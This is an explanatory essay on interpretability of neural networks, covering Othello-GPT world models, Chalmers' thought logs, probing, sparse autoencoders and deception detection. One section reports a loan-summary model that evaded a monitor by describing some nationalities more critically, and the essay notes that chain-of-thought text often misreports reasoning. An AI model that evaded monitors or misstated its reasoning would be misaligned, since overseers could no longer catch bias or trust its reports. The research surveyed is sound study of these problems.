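Nobody has explained a large language model as thoroughly as the network that adds modulo 113, and in 2025 researchers disagreed about whether trying to do so was sensible. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that we shouldn't expect to explain their behaviour through a manageable number of small mechanisms. They favoured starting from patterns across the whole network. In December, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, announced with his team at Google DeepMind that they had moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which they could measure progress. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious aim the same month.

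Hendrycks and Hiscott charge that the field is "reductionist", which here means explaining a whole only through its smallest parts. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels and that the lower ones aren't more real. This answers the charge, since the five dials are patterns across many neurons. But it doesn't show that people could find all the important mechanisms in a large model at any level.

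Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, it says that humans can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, provided that the system falls within a certain class of complexity, which they leave for others to define. They offer no argument for the principle, but think the field can't succeed unless at least a weaker version is true. The principle could fail if large models rely on what they call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. We might still know that a certain pattern of activations makes a model refuse a request without understanding what the pattern represents.

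It is also unclear what a complete explanation would be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". The five-dial formula leaves out 5% of the variation in the network's scores, which hardly matters to someone who wants to know how the network adds but could matter a great deal to someone who wants to prove that it will never make a mistake.

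The right aim therefore depends on what people want to do. The researchers who swapped the markers on chest X-rays didn't need to understand the rest of the network. They would have to understand much more to predict how it would handle scans from a machine that doesn't exist yet.

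## Reading beliefs out of a network that plays Othello

The explanation of the addition network describes an algorithm. People more often explain each other's behavior by what someone believes and wants, and some researchers hope to explain AI systems in the same way. A well-known test case is a network that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello without being shown a board.

Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on c3, white discs on d3 and e3, and nothing on f3. Black can play f3, which turns d3 and e3 black. If e3 were black, playing f3 would capture nothing along that row, and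 the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next square. The researchers didn't give it the rules or tell it which squares are next to each other. After training, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

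To test whether the network had simply memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, including on games with that opening. It had therefore learned something general about legal moves, though this result doesn't show what.

The researchers next used probes to look for information about the board in the network's activations. A probe is a small program that learns to read a fact from activations, such as whether e3 is empty, black or white. On new positions, the best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. Probes for an untrained copy of the network were wrong about 26% of the time, so the probes alone couldn't explain the low error rate. The trained network's activations do contain information about the board. But a network can contain information it doesn't use, as the three-activation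 network that misled a researcher did.

To find out whether Othello-GPT used the information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one square differently, then let the network finish its calculation. If they changed e3 from white to black in our example, f3 should drop out of the predicted moves. Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves. If the change had made no difference, the average would have been 2.68. The method worked even better on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have been in the network's training data.

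Chalmers distinguishes two conditions that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. One concerns information, or what the state correlates with, which researchers can test by probing. The other concerns use, or what the state affects, which they can test by intervention. Othello-GPT does well on both, and Chalmers thinks it has, in effect, attitudes about where the discs are.

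### Black discs or my discs

The probes that worked were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the probes were trained to identify whether each disc was black or white. When they trained linear probes to identify whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 99%.

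The difference comes from simple arithmetic. Let r be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = r × t.

No weighted sum of r and t can separate the black discs from the white ones, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them. A small neural network can, because it can do the equivalent of multiplying r by t, and the original probes had apparently done this part of the computation themselves.

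"The network represents e3 as black" was therefore a useful description but not quite the right one. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between it and "the network represents e3 as the current player's", so the two are equivalent for any given position, but they lead to different predictions about interventions. Someone who accepted the first would expect a certain change in the activations to make e3 black on every turn, whereas the change Nanda and colleagues used makes it black on Black's turns and white on White's.

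The board doesn't explain all of the network's moves either. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. But from about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have shortcuts. Altering the network's board in late positions still changed its moves as expected, so the network probably uses more than one method.

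Researchers call a representation like this a world model, and they disagree about whether having one amounts to understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says it does, in a limited sense, because Othello-GPT tracks changes to the board during the game and represents the squares in relation to one another. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if "understanding" means only that the network uses its representation of the board. But people may also expect something that understands a game to be able to learn new distinctions, and the experiments don't show that Othello-GPT can.

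### A list of attitudes

Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for explaining AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. He argues that knowing which concepts a system is using isn't enough. If we know only that the concept of war is active, we don't know whether the system represents that a war has started or that it hasn't. And if we know that it represents a war starting, we still need to know whether that is a belief or a goal.

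As a long-term challenge, Chalmers proposes building a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log starts with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. No log could list all of a system's attitudes, because a system that believes it will win arguably also believes that either it will win or it is raining, and so on without end. But a log might contain every attitude that is active at a given time.

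Lewis's interpreter had to produce a similar list for Karl, and Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI systems than for people. Researchers can find out almost everything about a network's algorithm and test what it would do under other conditions.

Suppose we had a log that was complete in this sense and entirely true, and that it recorded, just before the queen moved, a judgement that an enemy bishop was attacking it. The computer may have moved the queen because of that judgement or because it expected to win, and the log would contain the same entries either way. Unless we know which judgement the move depended on, we can't say whether the computer would have moved the queen if the bishop had been somewhere else.

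Chalmers suggests two extensions that would help, both of which add relations to the list. *Reason logging* links earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to produce, so we could see that the move depended on the expectation of winning. *Mechanism logging* records the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude, so an engineer might work out which attitudes would change if she removed part of the network.

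So knowing all of a system's attitudes wouldn't be enough to understand it. But a reductionist can again reply that the first log was missing some truths, such as that the computer moved its queen because it expected to win.

Even a log with all its links might leave something out. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) discusses an imaginary computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. If someone enters 641, a certain domino never falls. A complete record of the dominoes would show only that its neighbours never fell, and neither did theirs. A much better explanation is that 641 is prime. The paper also cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré's observation that most people, after checking every step of a proof, still want to know why the steps come in that order. Similarly, a reader might check every link in a long chess log without noticing that the computer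 was exchanging pieces to reach an ending it could win.

Someone could add the plan to the log only if the computer has an attitude towards the plan as a whole. It might have attitudes only towards individual exchanges. In that case, the plan would be a pattern across the log's entries, and the reader would have to find it for herself.

### Filling in the log

In January 2025 Chalmers assessed four existing methods and found that none could produce a thought log.

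*Causal tracing* is a method for finding where a network stores a fact. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers disrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer produces that answer, then restore the original activations in different places to see which bring it back. Certain activations in a middle layer are especially important. Researchers can alter that layer so that the model places the tower in Rome and even generates advice to fly there to see it. But if they ask the altered model about a tower in Rome, its answer doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower. The method also works on only one fact at a time, and nobody had extended it to goals or probabilities.

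*Probing* has to start with a question and a set of correct answers. The answers are easy to get for Othello, where a simple program can work out the board, but much harder to get for most things a language model might have beliefs about. Chalmers was encouraged by a 2024 method that uses separate probes to find names and countries, and another to find which name goes with which country. It can identify the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, for instance, without a probe for that particular sentence, but it is still limited to the kinds of proposition that researchers chose in advance.

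Another worry is that probes find accidental correlations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) compared networks with one another instead of training probes on the board. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, tried to map each one's activations onto another's, and found that the representations were very similar. This makes it less likely that the probes created the board they seemed to find, though the structure the networks share may not be a board. The models were also worse at looking ahead than at predicting a single move. When trained on the full set of random games, they made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time for one move, but about 3% to 6% of the time when they had to produce two in a row.

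*Sparse autoencoders* can be used without choosing a question in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the first one's activations as a long list of features, almost all of them inactive at any moment. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic obtained 34 million features from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with only about 100 active at a time. One seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude itself interpreted them. Another feature was active when the model flattered people, but Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering them.

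A list of active features may also leave out how concepts combine. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could be active whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. In 2025, Anthropic researchers came closer to a mechanism log when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, because they worked out how features affected one another as well as which were active.

The fourth method is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This reasoning is in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. But it often omits or misreports what led to the answer, and the method doesn't help with systems that don't reason this way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, still thought researchers could use it to label examples of deception in the models of the time, though they doubted it would be a complete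 solution in future. Written reasoning can be useful for this despite its omissions, because it can reveal a plan to mislead someone without mentioning everything else that affected the answer.

### More than one log

All four methods assume there is a correct log to find. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, challenges this assumption by applying the old worry about indeterminacy to AI systems. If interpretationism is true and several incompatible interpretations of a system are equally good, there is no unique sequence of beliefs and goals to record, so the log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find stricter constraints.

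"e3 is black" and "e3 is mine" seemed equally good interpretations until researchers looked at how the network encoded the board. Choosing between interpretations of a network's goals is harder. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 games between people who were trying to win. We could say that this network wants to win, or that it aims to name the move a strong player would make. These interpretations predict mostly the same moves, but they would differ in positions where strong players usually go wrong, so researchers could at least look for evidence there.

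Other rival logs may survive every test. The network has only received symbols for moves, so it may represent an abstract pattern that Othello boards happen to fit, and not discs on a board. Chalmers accepts that what a system represents may depend on its surroundings, but thinks we can often explain its behaviour using only the content that doesn't. That seems right for Othello-GPT, since both descriptions imply that altering the state of e3 will change whether f3 is a legal move. It matters little which rival log we use to explain the network if they agree about all such dependencies, and an experiment may be able to decide between them if they don't.

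### Lying, playing a part and changing one's mind

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome, so researchers who want to detect it need to know a system's attitudes. To test a detector, they also need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such examples.

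Something can mislead people without trying to. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. The dog may want its owner to have a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably not responding to what the owner believes.

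The same difficulty arises for a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications, while another copy made decisions from the summaries. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It might have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it might have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but say someone would have to investigate.

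Language models also readily play characters, and what they seem to believe can change with the prompt. Suppose a model normally says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. After a long prompt about an alternative history, it tells the user that the capital is Sydney. A researcher who compared the two answers might label the second a lie, but there are other possibilities:

| What the model may be doing | What we might expect if so |
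|---|---|
| Trying to mislead the user | It adapts its answer to what the user already suspects |
| Playing a part | It says "Canberra" if the user asks it to step outside the story |
| Relying on a belief that the prompt has changed | It uses "Sydney" in other tasks too, even when nobody would be misled |

To label the answer correctly, the researcher needs to know how it would change in different circumstances. So, like Karl's wife, she needs some understanding of the whole before she can know whether a single answer is a lie.

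The attitudes may also not belong to the model at all. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) compares conversations with language models to a role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons. On this view, the character in the conversation has the mental states, which are patterns that arise between the user and the model and are recorded in the conversation. The character who says "Sydney" and the one who says "Canberra" would then be different believers, and neither need be inconsistent. This would explain many shifts in apparent belief. But someone testing a deception detector usually wants to know what the model will do in other conversations too, so they would still have to explain which characters it plays and when.

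### Whether "belief" is the right word

Describing these systems in terms of belief and desire may be a mistake. The network trained on random games has no obvious desires, since its training rewarded it only for predicting legal moves. If a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action, the network's representation of the board isn't much like a belief.

Chalmers replies that we can use a broader category, generalised propositional attitudes. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, even if it doesn't literally believe or want anything. He accepts that an AI system's algorithm alone may explain everything it does, but he thinks this explanation would be too hard for people to follow, wouldn't give the system's reasons, and would miss generalisations. The description of Othello-GPT's board supports his last point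 because it covers a huge number of positions, though it doesn't require us to say that the network wants anything.

Interpretationists hold that a language model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia if attributing that belief to it is the best way to make sense of its answers. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to AI systems too freely. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. DeVita's objection concerns real beliefs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from using quasi-beliefs in an explanation. But the explanation is only as good as its predictions, and people may expect too much if they treat quasi-beliefs as real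 beliefs.

A dispositionalist would look at a wider range of the model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider dispositions to act as well as internal representations. A model that believed Canberra was the capital of Australia would be disposed to name it, to correct a pupil who wrote "Sydney", and to rely on it when planning a visit to parliament. Schwitzgebel could credit such a model with the "belief*", whether or not it felt anything.

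Models often match only part of such a pattern. Chalmers suggests that if a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, we can attribute a false belief to it. If its answer varies with the wording of the question, we can treat it as an in-between believer, as Schwitzgebel treats Juliet. For example, the model that researchers altered to treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome will send a tourist to Rome to see the tower, but it may not mention the tower to a tourist already there.
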